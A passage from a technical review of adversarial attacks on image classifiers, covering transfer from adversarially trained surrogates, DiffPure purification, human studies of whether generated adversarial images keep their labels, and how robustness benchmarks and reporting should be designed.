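To explain the transfer, Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients, which show how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the adversarially trained network therefore has to disturb features that other networks are likely to use too. A few such pictures can't establish this in general, but it agrees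 with the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns. A perturbation made on such a network would then contain fewer patterns that affect only closely related networks. This would explain why transfer was weaker within most families and stronger between families.

The same reasoning suggests testing adversarially trained surrogates on generated images. A standard classifier's gradient tends to add a faint perturbation to a diffusion model's output, which is why AdvDiff hardly transfers beyond its base rate. An adversarially trained surrogate should instead push the image towards visible features, perhaps without NatADiff's transformed copies. SCOOTER's results offer mixed support at best. ACA images made on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 transfer very well, but NCF images made on it transfer worse to transformers than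 the NCF images Collins and colleagues made on a standard ResNet-50. DiffAttack shows no consistent improvement.

The models in this study were only lightly defended, which limits what we can conclude about stronger defences. Awad and colleagues trained them with a perturbation budget of 2/255, an eighth of the budget in their transfer tests. They also used the loss on clean photographs to decide when to stop training the convolutional networks, which may favour less robust versions. Springer and colleagues found in 2021 that attacks built on surrogates with a little adversarial training transferred better than those built on standard or highly robust ones, so a larger training budget might well weaken the effect.

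The standard and adversarially trained versions were also trained with different recipes, because one set of weights came from TensorFlow's collection and Awad and colleagues trained the other. Other training choices could therefore explain some of the difference in transfer, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because the result was consistent across four quite different surrogates.

### Protection beyond the training budget

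A linear classifier shows why protection depends on the training budget. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The product y(w·x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The worst perturbation with an L∞ size of at most ε moves every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by

ε · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The prediction therefore survives every perturbation within the budget if

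y(w·x) > ε · ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training is designed to make this inequality hold for as many training images as possible at one chosen ε. Doubling ε doubles the right-hand side, so every image whose margin lies between the old and new values becomes vulnerable. The training objective provides little incentive to raise those margins further.

Accuracy falls gradually as perturbations grow, instead of collapsing at the training budget, because margins vary between images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Awad and colleagues shows this gradual decline under a 20-step white-box PGD attack.

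| Attack budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 60.6% |
| 1/255 | 45.3% |
| 2/255 (training budget) | 31.5% |
| 3/255 | 20.6% |
| 4/255 | 13.2% |
| 5/255 | 8.2% |

Even at the perturbation budget used in its training, the network misclassifies almost half of the images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed. Accuracy at that budget ranges from 20% to 41% across the 36 architectures. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss on average, but it does not guarantee that the network will classify any particular image correctly once it is perturbed.

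These models can still keep 48% accuracy under transferred perturbations of 16/255, eight times the training budget, because the inequality describes the worst direction and a surrogate's perturbation usually points in another. An adversarially trained DenseNet201, for example, keeps 46.6% accuracy on images perturbed at 16/255 using a standard DenseNet121, but only 9.7% under a white-box attack at 5/255. When the 16/255 perturbations come from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 instead, its accuracy falls to 6.9%. The attack and the budget are the same for both surrogates, so the difference must come from which patterns the perturbation contains. High accuracy under transferred perturbations larger than the training budget therefore doesn't show that a model is robust to all perturbations of that size.

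Generated images fall outside the perturbation budget altogether, because the training objective has no term for them. Adversarial training may still help indirectly by encouraging the network to use features that are better evidence for the class, but it may also do harm if it encourages the wrong features.

### Reliance on backgrounds

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues examined how adversarial training can increase a model's use of spurious features. They started with linear regression on core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. With enough data, ordinary regression gives the spurious features no weight, because they add no information about the label once the core features are known.

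Adversarial training changes this because it adds a cost for large weights. Under squared loss, the worst-case error for one example is

( |y − w·x| + ε · ‖w‖_q )²

where y is now the number to be predicted. The norm on the weights depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. An L2 budget gives the L2 norm of the weights, and an L∞ budget gives the sum of their absolute values.

When a core feature and a spurious feature have the same scale and nearly always agree, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make almost the same predictions. Splitting the weight lowers the L2 norm of the weights from 1 to about 0.71, so an L2 budget favors some reliance on the spurious feature. The sum of absolute weights is 1 in both cases, so an L∞ budget does not favor splitting when the scales are equal.

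A difference in scale between features matters more under L∞. Suppose the object's feature differs by 0.1 between two classes and the background's by 0.4. To move its output by 1, the model needs a weight of 10 on the object's feature or 2.5 on the background's. A perturbation of 4/255 can then shift the output by about 0.16 through the object's feature but only 0.04 through the background's. With a large enough perturbation budget, the model therefore does better to rely on the background, even if it sometimes indicates the wrong class.

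Moayeri and colleagues proved results that match these examples. Training with L1 or L2 budgets increases reliance on spurious features, while training with an L∞ budget does so only if the spurious features have the larger scale. A faint cue, such as a camera's noise pattern, needs a large weight to affect the output. That weight makes the cue easy to attack, so adversarial training penalizes it. If a standard model has learned such a cue, L∞ training should reduce its influence. Adversarial training can therefore raise or lower reliance on shortcuts, depending on the scale of the cue.

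The worrying photographs are those in which the background fills much of the frame. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained models on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than their standard counterparts did. In the ostrich picture, by contrast, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 concentrated on the animal, and its standard version concentrated partly on the background. The larger study is much better evidence, but both findings can hold, since a network may ignore fine background texture and still depend more on the broad colour and layout of the scene.

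Greater reliance on backgrounds should lower accuracy on ImageNet-A, because misleading backgrounds cause many of the errors there. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training did lower accuracy slightly. But the drop is hard to measure on this dataset with a ResNet-50, because a newly trained standard one gets only about 2% of the photographs right and so can lose only about two points. A fairer test would take a more accurate architecture, such as DeiT-base, which scores 28% after standard training on ImageNet, and compare two versions that differ only in adversarial training.

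Even so, the result rules out any large benefit for that network. By contrast, Orhan's Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 made far fewer errors on ImageNet-A but had almost no resistance to white-box PGD. Resistance to small perturbations and accuracy on difficult photographs can evidently improve separately, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

The NatADiff results don't show that adversarially trained models are more vulnerable than standard models to features of the wrong class, since both have about the same excess error. But if the two adversarially trained victims really had single-step training, they may have kept most of a standard model's features, and testing them would not reveal such an effect.

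### Removing perturbations with DiffPure

DiffPure leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the image by adding noise, then removing it with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to obscure an adversarial perturbation while preserving enough of the picture for the model to restore. Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure is not tied to one pixel budget, but it still relies on the attack being a weaker signal than the picture's real content.

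Collins and colleagues applied DiffPure to the images they had made on ResNet-50. The table shows error rates before and after purification, with averages for the same six standard models.

| Attack | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | Six other models before | Six other models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| NCF | 74.8% | 68.8% | 30.1% | 57.7% |
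| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 45.9% | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| AdvDiff, random class | 99.6% | 35.0% | 31.1% | 34.7% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% |

DiffPure removes almost everything specific to the surrogate, ResNet-50, from PGD, AutoAttack and AdvDiff images. After purification, ResNet-50 makes about as many errors on these images as the models that were not attacked. For DiffAttack images, a gap of only six points remains between the error rates of ResNet-50 and the other models.

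Purification is much less effective against errors that already transfer. On the six other models, NatADiff's similar-class images exceed the random-class AdvDiff images by 32.6 points before purification and 23.8 after it, so about three quarters of the gap remains. A diffusion model is unlikely to remove an ostrich's feathers from a picture of a bee if they look like part of the scene.

Purification nearly doubles the other models' error on recoloured (NCF) images, from 30.1% to 57.7%. Collins and colleagues suggest that the unusual colours make the noisy image unlike most of those the diffusion model has seen, so the model restores something other than the original. Ordinary damage from purification can't account for the whole rise, because error increases by 27.5 points for NCF but only about 14 for PGD and AutoAttack.

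That 14-point rise is a serious drawback. PGD images affect the six other models only slightly, so the rise is a fair estimate of DiffPure's effect on the classification of ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues do not report results for purified clean photographs, which would measure this effect directly.

For the six other models, purification prevents about 5 errors per 100 similar-class NatADiff images and causes about 14 per 100 ordinary photographs. By a rough calculation, it would lower the total number of errors only if more than about 73% of all the images were NatADiff images. Against white-box PGD on ResNet-50, purification prevents 77 or 78 errors per 100 attacked images and causes about 17 per 100 ordinary ones, so the threshold is about 18%.

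Adding DiffPure to adversarially trained classifiers only slightly reduces error on similar-class NatADiff images, from 65.3% to 61.0% for the ResNet and from 66.8% to 61.3% for the Inception network. It also raises error on PGD images, which both models already handled well, from 4.9% to 23.3% and from 8.1% to 26.5%, respectively.

These tests also favour the defence, because Collins and colleagues made every image without accounting for DiffPure. An attacker who knows about a purifier can optimise through it, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attack on purifiers succeeded on every image at 16/255. DiffPure's good results against PGD may therefore hold only against attackers who don't expect it.

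## Whether people still see the labelled object

Every success rate so far compares a classifier's answer with the class the attacker intended the image to show. This comparison is valid only if the image still shows that class. If an attack meant to produce a picture of a bee instead produces a clear picture of an ostrich, any good classifier will answer "ostrich", and the experiment will count each of these correct answers as a successful attack.

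Images that no longer show the labelled object make transfer look better than it is. Subtracting a base rate corrects for images that the generator gets wrong without any attack, but not for images that lose their class because of the attack.

### Two ways to lose the true class

Collins and colleagues found that raising μ, the weight of the class-overlap prompt in NatADiff, increased attack success on every victim classifier but also changed what the images showed. Some showed both classes, and in others the adversarial class completely replaced the true one. When they generated series of images from the same starting noise with μ rising from 0 to 0.5, the best value seemed to differ between pairs of classes, so a single setting is unlikely to preserve the true class for every pair.

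Pictures that show both classes are hard to score because an ImageNet classifier gives one answer, and if a bee and an ostrich are both in view, either answer is right. For this reason, Fazlija and colleagues excluded photographs with several ImageNet objects, such as a starfish on a sea anemone, from their SCOOTER dataset. NatADiff's second prompt, "ostrich and bee", comes close to describing such a picture.

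Collins and colleagues inspected images by hand at the standard setting of μ = 0.2 and found neither failure. They then ran a user study to check.

### The NatADiff user study

Twenty-two people each judged whether 60 randomly chosen NatADiff images contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither, for a total of 1,320 judgements. The images came from both the random-class and similar-class versions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Participants chose the true class 91% of the time, the adversarial class 7% and neither 2%. The inspection by hand had therefore probably missed some images in which the adversarial class had replaced the true class.

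We can work out how much this could matter. Let a be the attack success rate and v the share of images that no longer show the true class. In the worst case, all of those images count as successes, and the success rate among valid images is

(a − v) / (1 − v)

NatADiff's similar-class images from ResNet-50 fool Inception-v3 68.3% of the time. If 9% of the images are invalid (v = 9%), the corrected rate is about 65.2%. The correction is larger for classifiers that are harder to fool, because invalid images make up more of their apparent successes. For ViT-H, the rate falls from 45.3% to 39.9%.

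Images that no longer show their true class would have to be far more common to explain most of NatADiff's transfer. Inception-v3 misclassifies 68.3% of NatADiff's images and 35.0% of the random-class AdvDiff images, which serve as a rough base rate. About half of NatADiff's images would have to have lost their true class to account for the difference.

The share of lost labels could well be higher than 9% over all 1,000 classes. Collins and colleagues restricted the study to 148 classes that are easy to recognise, because untrained people often can't tell fine-grained classes such as dog breeds apart. The similar-class version often steers images towards classes that are this hard to distinguish from the original. If a picture of one terrier turns into a picture of another, most people won't notice, but a classifier that correctly names the new breed will count as fooled.

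The study also pools the two versions of the attack. If each supplied half of the images, the 9% could be an average of 18% for one version and 0% for the other. At 18%, the success rate on Inception-v3 would fall to about 61%, and NatADiff would still be ahead of PGD.

The 91% figure could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The reported answers have no category for "both", so some pictures with two objects are probably among the 91%. The question also named the true class, which may have helped people find it in pictures they would otherwise have called something else. On the other hand, some of the 9% may be ordinary human mistakes, and the study included no plain photographs to show how common those are.

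### Defective images from ViT-H

The user study doesn't cover images made on ViT-H. Those made with a random target class have visible defects that, according to Collins and colleagues, "artificially inflate" NatADiff's success rate. They think ViT-H separates unrelated classes so well that it is hard for the diffusion model to produce a natural image that ViT-H misclassifies, so strong guidance produces an unnatural one.

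Their small test of guidance strength fits this explanation. When they doubled the guidance strength s from 100 to 200 with ViT-H as the surrogate, the average error of the other eight classifiers rose from 45% to 77%. The Inception Score, an automatic quality measure where higher is better, fell from 3.9 to 2.9. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same doubling barely changed the score. Each setting had only 50 images, but we'd expect both a rise in every model's error and a drop in quality if the pictures were becoming harder to recognize.

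People may still recognise the object in an image with a defect. If a tiger with smeared stripes is still plainly a tiger, a classifier that calls it toilet paper has made a real mistake. Collins and colleagues didn't ask people what these images show, so the share of errors that are real mistakes is unknown.

The paper describes the defects as limited to the random-class images. The similar-class images from ViT-H score much better on the automatic metrics, but their Inception Score of 31.9 is still well below the scores for similar-class images from ResNet-50 (43.2) and Inception-v3 (47.0). The ViT-H images may therefore have a milder form of the same problem.

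### What SCOOTER asked people

Fazlija and colleagues ran a much larger human study, but it tested whether people can tell that an image has been edited at all.

The study invited 599 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and kept the ratings of 346. Participants had to pass a colour-blindness test, since several of the attacks change colours, and then pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each person who passed rated 50 unmodified photographs and 50 adversarial images from a single attack, in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more items checked attention, and anyone who failed two was excluded from the analysis. All the adversarial images had fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

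An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool here. It looks for a difference between two averages, and failing to find one doesn't show that the averages are the same, since the study may simply have been too small. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test instead, which starts from the assumption that the averages do differ by more than some margin. Let d be the average rating of unmodified photographs minus that of adversarial images. An attack passes only if the data reject both

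d < −0.2 and d > 0.2

at the 5% level. They chose the margin of 0.2 by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of unmodified photographs varied by almost that much between groups, so a smaller difference would mean little.

They later added GA-DMI-FSA as a seventh attack.

| Attack | Participants | Unmodified photographs | Adversarial images | Difference |
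|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 50 | 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.01 |

No attack passed the equivalence test. The smallest gap was five times the margin, so people could clearly see a difference, which failing the test would not prove by itself. The subtler attacks also made people less sure about the real photographs, whose average rating fell from about 1 to between 0.5 and 0.7.

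However, these participants knew to look for modifications, because the recruitment notice asked how good they were at detecting modified images and the instructions showed them examples of filters, noise and recolouring. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would presumably notice less. The sample was also young, with a median age of 29, and had a large share of South Africans.

### Looking unedited and showing the right object

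An image can look heavily edited and still show its true class. Fazlija and colleagues treat these as separate conditions in their own definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Write x for the original photograph, x' for the altered one, P_H(y | x) for the share of people who would give x the label y, and R_H(x) for how real people rate it. The two conditions are then

- same label: argmax_y P_H(y | x') = argmax_y P_H(y | x)
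- looks unedited: | E[R_H(x')] − E[R_H(x)] | ≤ Δ

where Δ is the margin, 0.2 in their study. The ratings test only whether the images look unedited. For an attacker who has to get past a human moderator, that may matter a great deal. For deciding whether a classifier has made a mistake, only the label counts.

How edited an image looks can be a poor guide to whether people still see the labelled object. People rated NCF's images as the most obviously edited of all. But NCF only changes colours, and a lizard with a red tint still looks like a lizard, so most of NCF's successes are probably valid errors. Classes that colour helps to define, such as "green lizard", are harder to judge. ACA's images got better ratings, but Fazlija and colleagues note that they usually show the main object in an abstract way. ACA therefore seems more likely than NCF to produce images that no longer fit their labels.

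Of the rated ACA images, 53% fooled all four standard models that Fazlija and colleagues tested, compared with 17% for DiffAttack and 4% for NCF. If people no longer see the labelled object in some images, that may explain part of this difference, but we can't determine how much from the published ratings because the participants never said what they saw.

Fazlija and colleagues checked whether the images that looked most edited were also the ones that fooled the most models. The rank correlation was close to zero for nearly every attack, and the strongest was −0.16, for DiffAttack. This is weak evidence against visible damage as the main cause of transfer, because the ACA, DiffAttack and NCF images had only about two ratings each on average, and such noisy scores would hide a moderate relationship.

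### Why automatic scores don't settle it

Papers on generated adversarial images usually report the Inception Score and FID in place of a human check. Neither uses the label that the image is supposed to have. The Inception Score runs an Inception classifier over the images and computes

IS = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here p(y | x) is the classifier's prediction for one image, p(y) is its average prediction over the whole set, and KL measures how much they differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. It doesn't depend on whether the images match their labels, so a sharp picture of an ostrich scores just as well when it is labelled "bee".

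FID has the same weakness because it compares whole sets of images. If half the bees in a set turned into ostriches and as many ostriches turned into bees, FID would hardly change, even though the labels on all those images would be wrong.

When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5 in NatADiff, the Inception Score improved from 26.1 to 32.0 and the FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs from 67.7 to 61.7. But true classes disappear at high values of μ. The scores can improve anyway, because an image that has switched completely to the adversarial class can still be a very good picture.

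FID also depends on the number of images used. With the same prompt and settings, Collins and colleagues got an FID of 66.5 from 2,000 images and 201.1 from 150. In SCOOTER, NCF's images scored best by far (147) and AdvPP's worst (1,865) on a metric closely related to FID, the reverse of how people judged them. But the NCF set held about 2,700 images and the AdvPP set only 241. Apart from cAdv, the six attacks rank in order of set size, with larger sets scoring better, so much of the disagreement with people may be due to sample size.

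Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid that problem, but they don't predict human ratings much better. Fazlija and colleagues tried fifteen of them. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and roughly zero for cAdv. Even a score that predicted these ratings perfectly would only measure how edited an image looks.

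### Pixel changes that alter what people see

A pixel budget is meant to guarantee that people still see the labelled object in the perturbed image, but whether they do depends on the size of the budget, the dataset and the direction of the change.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the label people would give an image while staying within the perturbation budget. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each digit, their program found the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to choose which pixels to change. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of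 the people agreed on a new label.

With an L∞ budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits. With a budget of 0.4 it changed 37%, and the changes made by hand succeeded 88% of the time.

On these images, a classifier can make the opposite of the usual mistake by keeping the original label when people now see something else. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that its accuracy stays at 87% or more under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with what people now saw only about 60% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer, so if people now read a 3 as a 5, a classifier that answered "5" would count as fooled.

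No simple measure of distance can guarantee that people still see the labelled object. If a measure always placed two images with the same label closer together than two with different labels, we could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest neighbour in a collection with one example of each class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem.

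Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are much larger than the 16/255 (about 0.06) used on ImageNet. But Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Co and colleagues in which even a 16/255 change, if patterned, makes a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. People see no meaning in random noise of the same size.

Attacks can also unintentionally change an image so that it no longer fits its label, at least when the model under attack is very robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 test images on which the attack had succeeded. The team called an image valid if two of the four raters classified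 it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants chose the same wrong class as the classifier, because the attack had made the image look like that class. The rest had no clearly recognizable object. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and can be hard to recognize even without an attack, but participants did about 25% better on the clean versions of the same images, so the attack caused much of the difficulty.

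Removing the 727 invalid images from the 10,000 test images lowers the classifier's error from 26.3% to 20.5%. The formula used for NatADiff gives the same answer, with a = 26.3% and v = 7.3%. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a person. It got 44% correct, while the people averaged about 64%.

The share of invalid images is probably much lower when the surrogate is a standard model. Bartoldson and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which images made on such models fooled only people who had very little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that people are easier to fool when the attacked network was trained for robustness, and this held for ImageNet pictures too.

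The perturbations that Awad and colleagues made on adversarially trained networks may also disturb features that people use. If so, people might make some of the same errors. Their networks had much lighter adversarial training than the CIFAR-10 classifier, but their attack budget was twice as large, so the 28% can't be used to estimate in how many of their images people would no longer see the labelled object.

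## What these differences mean for testing robustness

Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a thesis with a chapter on ImageNet-A, defines robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". That leaves open what changes the conditions, and by how much. For image classifiers, researchers usually want to know one of these:

- the error rate when an attacker makes the worst possible change within a stated pixel budget;
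- the error rate on hard but ordinary photographs that nobody has altered;
- the exposure to an attacker who may submit any image, as long as people still see the labelled object in it.

No test fully measures how vulnerable a classifier is to an attacker who can use any valid image, because nobody can list every such image. Testing with known attacks gives only a lower bound on the errors this attacker could cause. Ordinary photographs may even be enough. If a classifier gets 1% of ordinary cat photographs wrong, an attacker who can try 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that it gets wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

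### Whether the rankings agree

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, revised 2023), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested many classifiers against pixel-bounded attacks and against unforeseen attacks, meaning ones not used in the classifiers' training. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has eight main unforeseen attacks, including ones that warp the image, add snowflakes, or change the image in its JPEG-compressed form. All of them use the gradient of the classifier being attacked, so these are white-box tests. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

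| Classifier | Clean photographs | PGD, 4/255 | Mean of eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large vision transformer | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, adversarially trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarially trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (L2) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (L∞) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
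| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Adversarial training makes ResNet-50 more robust to both pixel-bounded perturbations and unforeseen attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two robustness scores correlate among adversarially trained models. The correlation does not hold when other models are included. ConvNeXt-V2-large is no more robust to pixel-bounded perturbations than a standard ResNet-50, yet it beats both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the unforeseen attacks.

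The average also doesn't show that which network is more robust depends on which of those attacks is used. Under the JPEG attack, ConvNeXt-V2-large gets 0.0% right and the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base gets 39.0%. Under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured shapes, ConvNeXt-V2-large gets 16.1% right and the adversarially trained network gets 2.5%.

When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 15.3% to zero. The eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% accuracy against them may be too high.

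Training a model against a stronger version of one attack can make it less robust to others. In the first version of their 2019 paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing L∞ budgets. They scored the models against each attack on a scale where 100 matches the accuracy of the best model adversarially trained against that attack. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score against six other attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. At 32/255, that average was 31.8.

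Rankings can also depend on whether the same distortions are random or optimised. With random settings for the eight ImageNet-UA distortions, the standard ResNet-50 is 55.2% accurate and the one adversarially trained on L2 perturbations is 43.2% accurate. With optimised settings, they score 1.6% and 13.9%. Much of the standard network's lead under random distortions comes from its higher accuracy on clean photographs. Random distortions reduce its accuracy by 20.9 points from that clean baseline, compared with 12.9 points for the L2-trained network. The L2-trained network therefore has less excess error under both random and optimised distortions.

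RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known accuracy within a perturbation budget. On its CIFAR-10 table in April 2026, the models in 33rd and 36th place scored 60.04% and 59.53%, a difference of about 50 test images out of 10,000. The lower-ranked model was more accurate on clean images, at 89.69% compared with 88.25%. Small differences in rank are therefore a poor reason to prefer one model over another.

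The CIFAR-10 models can't be tested on ImageNet-A, because they recognise only ten classes. RobustBench also ranks ImageNet models, but published ImageNet-A scores for its current entries are hard to find. The closest evidence, from models outside the leaderboard, indicates that a model can rank high on hard photographs without any resistance to small perturbations. Orhan's Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 did much better on ImageNet-A than the standard version but was just as weak against white-box PGD. DINOv3 also does well on ImageNet-A, although AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of its predecessor, DINOv2, to zero.

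### The case for pixel budgets

A perturbation budget turns robustness into a mathematical problem that different laboratories can work on separately. If two of them attack the same model with the same budget and get different accuracies, the lower figure is closer to the true worst case. RobustBench relies on this when it accepts outside evaluations that use attacks adapted to a particular defence, as a complement to AutoAttack. It generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop, because they often make gradients harder to follow without making the model much more robust. This would rule out DiffPure, which adds random noise.

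Budgets also make some testing mistakes easy to spot. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. PGD left DINOv2 with 16.7% accuracy at 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Over the same range, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. The small drop for DINOv2 suggested that PGD was failing on it, and testing with AutoAttack confirmed this.

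Some defences even come with a proof. Cohen and colleagues (2019) had a classifier vote on many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the winning class receives at least a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, apart from a small chance of error because p has to be estimated from samples. But it is a narrow guarantee. In an image of 150,528 values, an L2 size of 0.58 allows a change of only about 0.4/255 to every value.

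### The case against relying on them

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept that small perturbations are scientifically interesting but object to treating resistance to them as security. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could threaten only with changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling example.

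Real attackers usually have more freedom than a pixel bound allows. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping or footage filmed off a television screen. Spammers make images from scratch, so there is no original photograph to measure changes against. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

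Gilmer and colleagues also argue that pixel norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. The standard test also starts from a randomly drawn photograph, while many attackers can choose their own.

An attacker with no limit on perturbation size can still use a small perturbation that leaves the object recognisable. A classifier that fails a test limited to such perturbations will therefore also fail against this attacker, given the same knowledge of the model. Passing the test is little evidence that the classifier would withstand the other attacks this person could use. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism applies to claims that a classifier is secure because it passed. These tests are still useful for finding weak models and comparing defences against small perturbations.

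### Two invented classifiers

Suppose classifier A has had multi-step adversarial training, while classifier B has had standard training on many more photographs. A gets 26% of ordinary photographs wrong and B gets 12% wrong. We test both on 1,000 images of each of the following kinds:

- photographs altered by a white-box pixel attack at 4/255, all of which still show the labelled object;
- hard photographs, of which 50 turn out to have the wrong label;
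- generated images made to fool a third model, of which 100 no longer show the true class.

Every invalid image counts as an error for both classifiers. When the same generator runs without the attack, A misclassifies 40% of the valid images and B misclassifies 20%.

| Test | Classifier | Raw success rate | Error on valid images | Base rate | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | A | 60.0% | 60.0% | 26% | 34 points |
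| Pixel attack | B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 12% | 87 points |
| Hard photographs | A | 75.3% | 74.0% | 26% | 48 points |
| Hard photographs | B | 33.5% | 30.0% | 12% | 18 points |
| Generated images | A | 56.0% | 51.1% | 40% | 11 points |
| Generated images | B | 50.0% | 44.4% | 20% | 24 points |

A is clearly better under the pixel attack, and B is clearly better on the hard photographs, whichever column we use. On the generated images, B looks slightly more robust by raw success rate. Removing the invalid images lowers both rates by about five points and doesn't change the order. Subtracting the base rate reverses the order, because A already misclassifies 40% of the generator's ordinary images.

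B is still the better choice for classifying images like these, because it makes fewer errors on valid ones. But excess error better measures whether the attack transfers, and by that measure the attack works about twice as well on B.

Combining the three tests into one score would hide all this. The average raw success rate is 64% for A and 61% for B, but the average excess error is 31 points for A and 43 for B. Which one scores higher depends on the measure, and both averages depend on an arbitrary decision to weight the tests equally.

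### A reporting protocol

A transfer result should name the exact surrogate and state how it was trained, how many attempts the attack made per image and whether failures were discarded. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained victims look far more robust when the images come from standard surrogates. They suggest that evaluations of a new model should also report how well images made on it fool other models, since releasing the model gives attackers another surrogate.

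Alongside each percentage, papers should report the total number of images, how many fool the surrogate and how many of those also fool the victim. Readers can then calculate both the fooling rate defined by Gu and colleagues and the share of all images that fool both models. For altered photographs, papers should also report the victim's predictions on the originals. Fazlija and colleagues require a correct prediction on the original in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, because otherwise an attacker could leave a misclassified photograph unchanged and claim success.

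Clean photographs are not always a fair baseline, even for attacks that start from photographs. Kaufmann and colleagues optimised their eight unforeseen attacks on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on other classifiers. They also tested the same distortions with random settings, which serves as a control. The table gives error rates on 1,000 photographs, averaged over the eight attacks.

| Victim | Clean | Random distortions | Distortions optimised on ResNet-50 |
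|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 21.5% | 30.8% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 17.9% | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 28.9% | 41.8% | 49.6% |

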